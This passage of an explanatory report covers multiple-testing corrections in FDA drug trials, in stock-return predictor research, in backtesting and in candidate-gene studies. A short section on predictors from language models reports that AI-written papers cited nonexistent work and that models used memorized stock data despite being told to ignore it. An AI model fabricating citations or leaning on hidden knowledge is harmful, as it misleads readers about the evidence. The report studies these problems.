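Each trial has a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether it succeeds, such as deaths within two years. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) tells companies to name every primary and secondary outcome in advance, along with the time points, doses, patient groups and statistical tests. Companies should not change the plan once they have learned which patients received the drug and begun the analysis. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) adds that the plan for the main analysis should be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the results.

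The company then submits the data for each patient, and FDA statisticians rerun the analysis. They can check whether the company left out patients the plan said to include, and whether the result holds under other assumptions about patients who dropped out. Insurance reviewers, who mostly see coefficients and summary statistics, can rarely do this.

A significant result isn't enough for approval, because the effect also has to matter to patients.

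### Several outcomes in one trial

At a two-sided threshold of 0.05, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on one outcome. If success on any one of ten independent outcomes counts, the chance is about 22%. The FDA wants this overall chance kept to 2.5% across all primary and secondary outcomes.

One way to do this is the Holm procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of outcomes, as in a Bonferroni correction. If it passes, the next one faces 0.05 divided by the number of outcomes left, and so on until one fails. Suppose a heart drug's trial has four outcomes:

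| Outcome | p-value | Holm cut-off | Holm result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | 0.010 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | significant |
| Symptoms | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | significant |
| Walking distance | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | not significant, so stop |
| Deaths | 0.200 | none | not tested |

A plain Bonferroni correction would have accepted only hospital admissions.

In a fixed-sequence procedure, the company instead ranks the outcomes before the trial and tests them in that order, each at the full 0.05, until one fails. With the order in the table, admissions, symptoms and walking distance would all pass. If the company had ranked deaths second, it could claim only the effect on admissions. A company that chose the order after seeing the p-values would in effect be testing every outcome at 0.05 with no correction.

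Secondary outcomes can support a claim only if the primary outcome succeeds first. For some diseases, the FDA wants a drug to succeed on two primary outcomes. This does not raise the chance of a false positive, but it makes a useful drug more likely to fail. If a trial has 80% power for each of two independent outcomes, it has only 64% power for both. The FDA does not let companies compensate by raising the significance threshold for each outcome to 0.06 or 0.07.

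### Why two positive trials are strong evidence

For decades, the FDA generally expected two positive trials. A useless drug has a 0.025 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, so its chance of appearing beneficial in both of two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

As with the lender's variables, the share of false positives among the drugs that pass depends on how many of the drugs tested are useful. The next table assumes that each trial has 90% power.

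| Useful drugs among those tested | False positives after one positive trial | False positives after two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

A single trial with a one-sided threshold of 0.000625 would give a useless drug the same 1-in-1,600 chance of passing. But a second trial can also expose a flaw in the first, such as side effects that reveal to patients which treatment they are getting. This works best if the trials differ because, as the FDA points out, two identical trials can share a flaw.

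The calculation also assumes that the company ran only two trials. If it ran five and counted the best two, a useless drug would have about a 1 in 170 chance of passing. The FDA says it considers all relevant trials, and a well-run trial that rules out a meaningful benefit can undermine positive ones.

### One trial becomes the default

Congress has allowed the FDA to approve drugs based on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" since 1997. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the FDA used this option often enough that, from 2017 on, the most common number of studies behind a new drug was one.

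In February 2026 the FDA made one pivotal trial the default. Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics center, and Martin Makary, then its commissioner, announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They accept that a second trial lowers the chance of a false positive, but argue that this matters most when companies test substances with little reason to expect a benefit. Developers now often know how a drug works and can measure its effects on the body along the way. A second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years, and two badly designed trials can both mislead. They would still ask for more than one trial if, for example, a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measures only a short-term effect.

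They argue, in effect, that most drugs now belong near the bottom of the table above, where one trial is fairly reliable. But nobody knows the true share of useful drugs for a given mechanism, and developers have an interest in overestimating it.

The FDA followed in June with revised draft guidance describing two routes to approval on a single trial. In one, the company adds strong outside evidence, typically from trials in a related disease or of similar drugs. In the other, early-phase studies can be enough as supporting evidence, but the trial itself must be highly persuasive. The FDA warns that the usual threshold may let through too many false positives if there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work, and it may want a stricter one in such cases. It may accept a looser one for severe or rare diseases with few treatments.

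Former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the change, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 but ask for statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05", as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports. In September the European regulators' leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default. Prasad and Makary have since left their posts, and the guidance was still a draft in early December.

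### Interferon gamma-1b: a subgroup found afterwards

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. In the early 2000s the biotechnology company InterMune tested interferon gamma-1b in 330 patients with the disease. The company already sold the drug for two rare diseases. It looked promising because it slowed scar-forming cells in the laboratory and an Austrian trial of 18 patients had reported better lung function.

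The drug showed no significant benefit on the primary outcome, the time until a patient's disease worsened or the patient died (p = 0.52). Fewer patients died on the drug than on the placebo, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.08). InterMune's analysts then divided the patients by how severe their disease had been at the start. Among those with mild to moderate disease, the drug appeared to cut deaths by about 70% (p = 0.004).

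| Patients | Deaths on interferon | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the first trial | 16 of 162 (10%) | 28 of 168 (17%) |
| Mild to moderate disease | 6 of 126 (5%) | 21 of 128 (16%) |
| Severe disease | 10 of 36 (28%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Later trial, mild to moderate disease | 80 of 551 (15%) | 35 of 275 (13%) |

A p-value of 0.004 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 12 tests. Three outcomes and five ways of grouping the patients would make 15 tests, and nobody knows how many groupings the company would have tried if this one had failed. The pattern was also odd, because the drug would have to save most of the healthier patients but do nothing for the sicker ones, or harm them.

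FDA staff told InterMune it would need another trial. The next day, in August 2002, the company issued a press release whose headline announced data "demonstrating survival benefit". The release mentioned that the primary outcome had missed significance, but not that the company had chosen the subgroup after seeing the results.

InterMune then ran a trial of 826 patients with mild to moderate disease, with survival as the primary outcome. The company stopped the trial in 2007 because the drug showed no benefit. The death rate was slightly higher on the drug, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

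In 2009 a federal jury convicted W. Scott Harkonen, InterMune's former chief executive, of wire fraud over the press release but acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The judge sentenced him to probation, with six months of home confinement, and fined him $20,000. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021.

His defenders objected that every number in the release was correct and that scientists often disagree about what a p-value shows. Prosecutors focused on the claim that the data *demonstrated* a benefit. In its 2017 draft guidance, quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the FDA wrote that unplanned analyses of a failed trial may suggest ideas for future research but "do not yield definitive results".

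The FDA never approved the drug for lung fibrosis, so the fixed plan kept a chance finding off the label. But because the drug was already on the market, doctors could still prescribe it for that disease, and many did.

### Carvedilol: a large effect on an unplanned outcome

Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart, and doctors had long thought such drugs dangerous for people with heart failure. In the early 1990s, its developers tested it in four linked US trials with 1,094 patients. The planned primary outcomes were mostly measures such as exercise capacity and quality of life. Only one trial met its primary outcome. It enrolled patients with mild disease and measured whether the disease got worse.

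A safety board was also counting deaths, and in early 1995 it recommended stopping the trials because 31 of 398 patients on placebo had died (7.8%), compared with 22 of 696 on carvedilol (3.2%). The estimated reduction in the risk of death was 65% (p < 0.001).

In May 1996, the FDA's advisory committee declined to recommend approving carvedilol for heart failure. Two statisticians later debated the issue in *Controlled Clinical Trials*. Lemuel Moyé, a member of the committee, argued that nobody could interpret the p-value for deaths because the planners had not set aside any of the 0.05 significance level for it. If carvedilol had improved exercise but not survival, the company would have claimed success on exercise. Lloyd Fisher replied that death is unlike other outcomes because everyone cares about it, it is hard to measure in a biased way, and refusing to act on evidence about it could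 lead to more deaths.

The evidence was much stronger than InterMune's. A simple comparison of the two death rates gives a p-value of about 0.0006, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for about 80 tests. The effect also appeared in the patient group as a whole, so it didn't depend on finding the right subgroup.

But there were only 53 deaths, and a trial that stops early because of a striking result tends to exaggerate the effect. Vesnarinone, a different heart failure drug, gave the committee another reason for caution. A trial had reported in 1993 that it cut deaths by 62%, but a later trial with eight times as many patients found that the same dose increased deaths.

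The company returned with more analyses and a trial from Australia and New Zealand. The committee changed its recommendation in early 1997, and the FDA approved carvedilol for heart failure that May, a year after the first vote. As with interferon, doctors could already prescribe it, because the FDA had approved it for high blood pressure in 1995.

The COPERNICUS trial confirmed the benefit in 2001, this time with death as the primary outcome. Among 2,289 patients with severe heart failure, 190 died on placebo and 130 on carvedilol, a 35% reduction in risk. This was about half the reduction first reported, though these patients were sicker than the earlier ones.

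Better planning could have avoided much of the dispute. Moyé later proposed a method, which the FDA now describes in its guidance, for dividing the 0.05 among outcomes in advance so that (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) = 0.95. If the planners had given 0.04 to exercise, about 0.01 would have been left for deaths, and the result for deaths would have passed easily.

Dividing the threshold can also go wrong. In CAPRICORN, a trial of carvedilol after heart attacks, the primary outcome was originally death. During the trial, its leaders worried that too few patients would die to show an effect, so they assigned 0.045 of the 0.05 threshold to a combined outcome of death or hospital admission and left 0.005 for death alone. Carvedilol did not significantly reduce the combined outcome (p = 0.30). Deaths were 12% with carvedilol and 15% without it (p = 0.03), a difference that would have passed the original threshold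 but missed the new one. The FDA still approved carvedilol for this use in 2003, relying on judgment and the other carvedilol trials as well as the formal test.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Companies give the FDA their trial plans privately. Since 2000, researchers have also been able to register trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Medical journals and US law later required registration for many trials.

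*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%), according to The Publication Plan's summary, *Likelihood of “negative” publications from large NHLBI clinical trials has increased* (2015).

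One explanation is that researchers could no longer choose the primary outcome after seeing which one had worked. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers could have made that outcome primary in all 12, the success rate would have been close to that of the earlier trials.

The comparison can't prove this. The registry opened in 2000, so registered trials are also newer, and anything else that changed around then could have contributed. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which leaves less for a new drug to add, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin checked some alternatives. Registration had the strongest association with the decline, and neither greater use of active treatments as the comparison nor a fall in industry sponsorship easily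 explained it, according to beSpacific's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Increased over Time*. The BMJ (2015) reported that publication bias didn't explain it either, since 88% of the trials had been published. But only 19 trials were positive, which is little data for separating one cause from another.

Registration also works only if someone compares the plan with the published report. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues made this comparison in *JAMA* for 147 properly registered trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. In 46 of them (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The researchers could tell what kind of result the change favored in 23 of these cases, and in 19 of the 23 it favored a statistically significant one. The registered plans were public, but evidently the journals' reviewers had not checked them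 or had let the changes pass.

### What a model developer would have to change

The FDA's method works because the plan is older than the data. A lender usually has years of loan records before it starts, so adding a plan to its filing wouldn't show that nobody had already searched them. The test has to use loans whose outcomes nobody knew on the date of the plan.

The lender would also have to fix a short list of candidate variables in advance. Suppose it submitted all 5,000 from the earlier example, predicted the direction of each relationship and required each to pass in two new samples, as a drug would in two trials. About three of the 4,950 noise variables would still pass (4,950 × 0.000625).

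The lender would do better to search its old records freely and then submit only the 40 variables with the smallest p-values for testing on new data. About 23 of these are real and 17 are noise. The Bonferroni cut-off would be 0.00125, based on 40 tests rather than 5,000 because the search ended before the new data existed. A noise variable's chance of passing in the predicted direction is half that, or 1 in 1,600, the same as a useless drug's chance of passing two trials. All 17 noise variables would probably fail. In a new sample as large as the first, only about eight of the 23 real variables would pass, and the lender would need about twice as many loans to restore 80% power.

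The regulator would need to receive the plan, including the definition of default and the rules for excluding loans, on the day the lender fixed it. Afterwards it would need the loan-level data so that its own analysts could repeat the test. It would also need a list of any earlier plans that had failed, because otherwise a lender could file ten plans and mention only the one that worked.

The main drawback is delay. If default means missing payments within two years, the lender has to wait at least that long for its new data, and each later change to the variables would need another test. A regulator could reduce the harm from this delay by letting the lender use the rule on a limited scale in the meantime. But the lender would then see defaults only among the applicants it approved, whereas a drug trial also follows the patients on placebo.

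## Stock-return predictors: thresholds tested against later data

A lender that tests its variables on future loans has to wait years for the results. For stocks, much of the later data already exists. Since the 1970s, researchers have published hundreds of variables that seemed to predict which stocks would do well, and later returns show how many kept working.

### Predictors and t-statistics

A return predictor is a fact about a company, such as its size or how fast its assets are growing, that might indicate whether its shares will do better than others. To test one, a researcher typically sorts stocks by it at regular intervals and calculates what an investor would have earned by buying the top tenth and selling short the bottom tenth. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, and profits if the price falls.) If the predictor is worthless, this long-short portfolio should earn about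 zero on average.

The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that average. Suppose a portfolio earned an average of 0.5% a month for 20 years, and its monthly returns had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The standard error is 3.5/√240 = 0.23 points, so the t-statistic is about 2.2. A t-statistic of 2 corresponds to a p-value just under 0.05, and 3 to a p-value of about 0.003. For decades, researchers in finance mostly treated 2 as high enough.

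### A higher hurdle

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argued that the usual significance threshold was not enough, because so many people had searched the same stock returns. They counted 316 factors in 313 papers, using "factor" to cover most return predictors. The true number of attempts is higher, since they sampled only some working papers and most failed factors go unpublished. In an invented example, researchers try 700 factors and publish 100, of which 50 are worthless, and journal readers see only those 100.

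Harvey and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, the Holm correction, and a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that allows for any pattern of correlation between tests to the published record, year by year from 1967. The required t-statistic rises as the number of factors grows. For 316 factors, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/316 = 0.00016, or a t-statistic of 3.78. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% gives a t-statistic of 2.78. They recommend a t-statistic above 3.0, which is therefore fairly lenient, and they say a case could be made for a higher one.

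They also wrote that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". That conclusion depends on the correction used. Of 296 published factors with significant results, 158 miss the Bonferroni hurdle but only 80 miss the 5% false-discovery hurdle. A factor that misses a corrected hurdle may still be real, like the lender's 47 real variables that Bonferroni missed. However, counting unpublished failures would raise the hurdle, so more of the published factors could miss it.

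### Returns after the sample ended

Later returns are a more direct check. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors through three periods: the years covered by the original study, the time between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

Few investors know about a predictor between the end of the original sample and publication, so a fall in returns during that gap mostly reflects luck in the original result. Returns in the gap were 26% lower than in the original sample. McLean and Pontiff treat this figure as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, because some traders may already have read early drafts. After publication, returns were 58% lower than in the original sample. They attribute the additional 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the research, which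 moved prices and reduced the remaining profit.

The upper limit may be higher than 26%. Harvey and colleagues point out that McLean and Pontiff dropped 12 of the 97 predictors because they could not reproduce the original results. If those 12 had lost their entire return, the average fall in the gap would have been about 35%.

A fall in returns is also hard to date. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, split the history of published predictors in three ways, each suited to a different explanation. Returns are in basis points a month (100 basis points equal 1%).

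| Where the history is split | Average date | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the original study's data | February 2000 | 72 | 37 |
| Arrival of high-speed internet | December 2004 | 71 | 31 |
| Wherever the split fits the data best | March 2001 | 80 | 25 |

All three show a large drop, so the table can't show whether luck, publication or cheaper trading caused it. With typical monthly volatility of 350 basis points, the average monthly return over five years has a standard error of 45 basis points, which is larger than the drop for many predictors.

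The reason a predictor performs worse in later data matters because a stricter significance threshold in the original study could have excluded a pattern that arose by chance, but not a real one that disappeared as traders exploited it.

### Do most predictors replicate?

*Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) suggests that significance thresholds mostly fail to protect against spurious return predictors. The paper rebuilt 452 anomalies, return patterns that standard theory doesn't explain, and found that 65% had a t-statistic below 1.96 and 82% fell below the multiple-testing threshold of 2.78. Among anomalies related to trading frictions, such as how easily investors can trade a stock, 96% fell below 1.96.

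Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached the opposite conclusion from 153 factors. The investment firm Alpha Architect, in *Factors are global respectable and repeatable*, puts their replication rate at 82%, against 35% in more pessimistic work. Both teams used much of the same US stock history but made different choices:

| Choice | Hou and colleagues | Jensen and colleagues |
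|---|---|---|
| Weight of each stock | Its market value | Its market value, with a cap on the largest companies |
| Groups compared | Top and bottom tenths | Top and bottom thirds |
| Return tested | The raw average | The part that exposure to the overall market doesn't explain |
| Predictors counted | All 452, including some that were not significant originally | Only those the original studies found significant |
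| Test | Each predictor separately | All of them together, in one Bayesian model |

The weighting matters because more than half of US stocks are microcaps, tiny companies that make up only about 3% of the market's value. Many original studies gave every stock equal weight, so microcaps dominated their results. Hou and colleagues argue that a pattern found only in microcaps is of little use to investors, because these shares are expensive to trade. That is a fair objection to a trading strategy, but it doesn't show that the original findings were noise.

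Under a Bonferroni correction, each new factor makes it harder for the others to pass. Jensen and colleagues instead sort factors into 13 themes and use a Bayesian model, which starts by assuming that each factor earns nothing beyond its market exposure. If several related factors, such as measures of company investment, all predict returns, the model counts each as evidence for the others. Jensen and colleagues report that the number of factors therefore strengthens the evidence, and that the factors also work in a new data set covering 93 countries. The foreign data are more persuasive than the number of factors, because related US factors can all do well by chance in the same years.

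The two replication rates thus measure different things. A lender would face an equivalent dispute over whether a variable that predicts default only on very small loans has "failed".

### Mining 29,000 ratios

Harvey and colleagues would set a lower hurdle for a factor derived from economic theory, because they think theory leaves less room for data mining. Insurance regulators who ask for a rational explanation of each variable rely on a similar belief. Chen and colleagues tested this belief by comparing published predictors with ones a computer had picked without any theory.

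They took 241 items from company accounts, added market value, and divided each of these by each of the 65 items that are rarely zero or negative. They also divided the yearly change in each item by the previous year's value of another. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios, most of which no economist would have thought to try.

The researchers compared the mined ratios with 173 predictors published in journals. For each predictor, they searched the ratios over the years the original paper had used and kept every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 or below -2, about 6,000 each time. They rescaled all the returns to 100 basis points a month in the original years, then measured the returns in later years. The published predictors kept a little over half of their return and the mined ratios kept about half, a difference of roughly 2 basis points a month.

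The result changed little when they matched each published predictor only with ratios that had similar returns and t-statistics, or excluded ratios correlated with it. They also compared the two best-known predictors with similar mined ratios. Book-to-market, which compares a company's accounting value with its share price, earned about 61 basis points a month after 1991, while the 163 mined ratios most like it earned 65. Momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, earned 72, compared with 52 for its 44 mined counterparts.

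About 6,000 of the 29,315 ratios passed the threshold of 2. If every ratio had been noise, only about 1,330 would have passed on average. So noise probably made up no more than about 22% of those that passed, compared with 86% in the lender's search, even though the lender had only 5,000 candidates. Accounting data contain many real relationships with returns, and some of them recur in dozens of ratios.

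A second pool gave the opposite result. Following a suggestion by Campbell Harvey, Chen and colleagues built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for example by buying stocks whose symbols start with A and shorting those that start with B. They again kept the portfolios with a t-statistic above 2, and these earned about zero afterwards. Keeping only the top 5% by t-statistic didn't help.

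The threshold was the same in both pools, but the smaller pool gave worse results. In the accounting pool, even a very loose screen of 0.5 lowered later returns only moderately. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the quality of the data matters, not the amount of mining. This is true of the average return of everything that passes, if a larger pool has the same mix of real and worthless candidates. But the amount of mining still matters to someone who picks the best result, or to a regulator who wants assurance about each variable.

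Returns on the mined ratios also fell late. Chen and colleagues selected the 20 accounting items that had the highest average t-statistics as numerators from 1963 to 1980. These included growth in assets, inventories and debt, themes that economists mostly published years or decades later. The items earned as much on average from 1981 to 2004 as before, but only about a third as much from 2005 to 2023. Chance findings would have disappeared right after 1980, so most of these relationships were probably real and then weakened when the market changed.

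### How much a plausible story added

Chen and colleagues also read each paper to see how its authors explained their predictor. For 34 of the 173, the explanation was risk. Companies that own a lot of real estate, for instance, might suffer more in a bad economy, so investors would demand a higher return for holding their shares. For 105, the explanation was mispricing caused by investors' mistakes. The other 34 papers did not clearly fit either category.

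Risk-based predictors lost about 66% of their returns after the original sample, compared with 43% for the other predictors. The gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that risk-based predictors decline more than others. But their returns clearly fell, even though returns that compensate for risk ought to last best, since publishing a risk doesn't remove it.

Mathematical models didn't help either. Only 24 predictors came with one, and those with more rigorous models had lower later returns. The real-estate predictor was supported by a detailed model of the whole economy, calibrated to US data, but earned 8 basis points a month between 2005 and 2023.

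Defenders of theory can reasonably reply that the accounting pool reflects some human judgment, because accountants and data vendors record items that they expect investors to care about. They can also point out that anyone could have rejected the ticker portfolios without a significance test, because there is no sensible reason they should work. Requiring plausibility may therefore help most when researchers choose which data to search, before they calculate any p-values.

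If theory did find sturdier predictors, investors who read the journals may also have traded them more heavily and cancelled out the advantage. Chen and colleagues concede that they can't identify why published predictors did no better. They also tested predictors one at a time, and only those published between 1973 and 2016. Many of the theories may have been written after the results were in, which would make the study a poor test of theories written beforehand.

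In 2020 Tarun Chordia, Amit Goyal and Alessio Saretto generated more than two million trading strategies and estimated that about 45% of the discoveries from such a search would be false without a correction for multiple tests. They put the proper t-statistic threshold at 3.4 to 3.8, depending on the test. Jensen and colleagues maintain that researchers should interpret factors in light of economic theory, although they use theory mainly to judge groups of related factors.

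The published explanations had passed a peer review that takes about five years on average, yet they added almost nothing to the evidence from a t-statistic above 2. This is discouraging for an insurance reviewer, because an explanation in a rate filing gets far less scrutiny. An important difference is that investors who learn of a profitable pattern in stock returns can trade it away, while a bad road keeps producing claims however many insurers know about it.

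### The best of 200 worthless strategies

Investment firms have the same problem in their private research. Before risking money, a firm runs a backtest, which calculates how a strategy would have performed on past prices. Trying many versions of a strategy and keeping the best one is called backtest overfitting.

Harvey (2015) illustrated this in a lecture with 200 random series that had an average return of zero and volatility of 15%. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of cash, divided by its volatility. If each series represents ten years of results from a worthless strategy, its annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√10 = 0.32. The best of 200 independent strategies of this kind will typically be about 2.75 standard errors above zero, which gives it a Sharpe ratio of 0.87 and an apparent return of 0.87 × 15% = 13%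 a year.

| Worthless strategies tried | Typical t-statistic of the best | Its Sharpe ratio | Its apparent yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 7% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.02 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 3.68 | 1.16 | 17% |

Each of these strategies still has an expected return of zero over the next ten years. A hurdle of 3.0 would reject the best of 200 strategies about three times out of four, but the best of 1,000 only about one time in four.

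The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, compares a strategy with the best result that luck would produce. The analyst first calculates that benchmark:

SR₀ = s × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here N is the number of independent strategies tried, s is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The deflated ratio is then:

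DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of the return distribution. A strategy that earns small, steady gains but occasionally suffers a huge loss gets a lower score.

For a strategy with normally distributed returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over 120 months (0.289 per month), the formula gives 0.999 if no other strategy was tried, because there is no benchmark to subtract. With s = 1/√120, the result falls to 0.94 if the strategy was the best of 10, 0.65 if it was the best of 200, and 0.46 if it was the best of 1,000. Analysts usually want 0.95, so the result for the best of 200 is well short. Like a p-value, the result is easy to misread. A value of 0.65 does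 not mean that the strategy has a 65% chance of working.

The formula requires an accurate count of the versions tried, N. If a firm tried 1,000 versions but reports only 10, the formula gives 0.94 instead of 0.46. Even an honest firm can't be sure of N when its strategies overlap, and an insurer has the same problem with near-duplicate variables.

### When a holdout stops being one

Holdout data remove the need for a count only as long as they don't influence the model. Each time a developer checks a model against the holdout data and changes something in response, information from those data leaks into the model.

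Cynthia Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this in *Science* in 2015. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. Their simulated analyst kept the features that correlated noticeably with the label, in the same direction, in both sets. About 500 features pass this screen by chance. A simple model that added them up was about 63% accurate on the holdout, but it could do no better than chance on new data. Requiring the same sign in both samples, as a reviewer might, meant using the holdout to choose the features, so it was no longer an independent test of the model.

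The remedy they proposed, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the data. The analyst submits a question, such as a model's accuracy, and the program calculates the answer on both sets:

1. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout.
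2. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, if a model scores 0.62 in training and 0.51 on the holdout, the analyst sees the holdout score with a little noise added, roughly 0.51, which is a sign of overfitting. If the model scores 0.52 and 0.51, the analyst sees the training score, 0.52. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any answer can depend on one person's record. This technique lets the analyst ask a very large number of questions, provided only a limited number reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, the reusable holdout correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%.

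A regulator could run such a program on loan records that lenders never see. It would suit lenders with millions of loans better than stock researchers, who have only a few hundred months of returns and would need a lot of noise or a tiny budget. It also relies on future cases resembling the holdout, so it wouldn't have caught the predictors that faded after 2004.

Stock researchers also already know the history they hold out for testing. Someone who sets aside 2008, for example, remembers the crash. Harvey and colleagues therefore argue that a real out-of-sample test needs future data.

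### Predictors from language models

In 2025 Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov mined more than 30,000 accounting signals and found 96 that passed a demanding set of statistical tests. They then had language models write three complete academic papers about each one. The 288 papers gave the signals inventive names, offered different theoretical reasons for the same result, and occasionally cited work that does not exist. Novy-Marx and Velikov warned that this could industrialize the practice of inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results. An insurer that needed a rational explanation for each of 40 variables could use the same method.

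Other developers have tried to constrain the search for predictors. AlphaAgent, a 2025 system that uses language models to propose them, penalizes formulas that are complicated or too similar to known ones, and checks that each formula matches the hypothesis behind it. These limits may reduce overfitting, but the last check can't rule out hypotheses chosen because they were already likely to fit the data.

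A language model may also have seen the outcomes it is asked to predict in its training data. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu showed that models could recall exact past values of stock indexes and economic statistics from the period their training covered. Telling a model to ignore anything after a certain date did not reliably prevent this. A backtest on those years could therefore look excellent even if researchers ran only one test and tuned nothing, and no correction for multiple testing would detect the problem. FINSABER, a 2025 project, retested language-model trading strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks, and found that much of the advantage reported in earlier, narrower tests disappeared.

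Testing is safest on months after the model's training data end, but those months accumulate slowly. At the monthly volatility used earlier, 3.5 percentage points, a predictor that really earns 0.5% a month takes about 16 years, on average, to reach a t-statistic of 2, and nearly 37 years to reach 3.

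## Gene studies: a strict threshold that worked, and its limits for prediction

Investors may have to wait decades for enough new data to test a predictor, but geneticists can recruit more people, and some of their studies now include millions. After an earlier approach failed, geneticists also adopted a significance threshold a million times stricter than 0.05, and the findings that pass it have mostly held up.

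### Candidate genes for depression

Human DNA differs between people at millions of positions, called variants. Most variants have two versions, and each person has zero, one or two copies of a given version. In the 1990s, measuring variants was expensive, so researchers tested a few in genes they had a biological reason to suspect. These were known as candidate-gene studies.

For depression, the most popular candidate was 5-HTTLPR, a variant in a gene that helps regulate serotonin, the brain chemical that many antidepressants act on. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried its short version. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 review, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links to depression, but few groups agreed.

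The studies were far too small. Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, cite a review of 103 psychiatric studies like Caspi's, which had a median of 345 participants. In that literature, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate them were. The strongest variant researchers had since found for depression changes the odds by only about 4% per copy, and a study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 threshold. A study of 345 people would detect it about 6% of the time, and a variant with no effect would pass the same threshold 5% of the time. A significant result in a study of that size was therefore almost no evidence of a real effect.

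Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten depression studies. They registered their analysis in advance and used data on 621,214 people, with 62,138 to 443,264 in each analysis. For 16 of the genes, most earlier studies had examined the same variant. They tested whether each of these variants was associated with up to eight measures of depression, then whether its effect depended on childhood abuse, other trauma or poverty.

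That came to about 640 tests. The threshold was 0.05/16 = 0.0031, which corrects for testing 16 variants but not for testing each one in many ways. About two results would be expected to pass by chance, and only one passed. 5-HTTLPR did not pass in any test. Childhood trauma itself raised the odds of depression by 66%, so the data were good enough to reveal a real influence. In simulations, the study could still detect effects large enough for small studies to find, even when half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records were set by coin toss.

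As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. Researchers had a plausible biological explanation for each one, much like the rational explanations that insurance regulators request.

One of the candidates, DRD2, may still have been a good guess. This gene affects the brain's response to dopamine, and it passed a test of the whole gene in one of the two data sets. In *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), which covers 688,808 people with depression and 4.4 million without, DRD2 had the strongest association of 18,737 genes. The old studies could not have distinguished it from the other candidates.

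The review *Major Depressive Disorder* reports that a panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended abandoning candidate-gene studies of psychiatric traits. Some researchers still publish them. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026), a review of studies on exercise, warns that such work has often combined modest samples with flexible analysis.

### A threshold for a million tests

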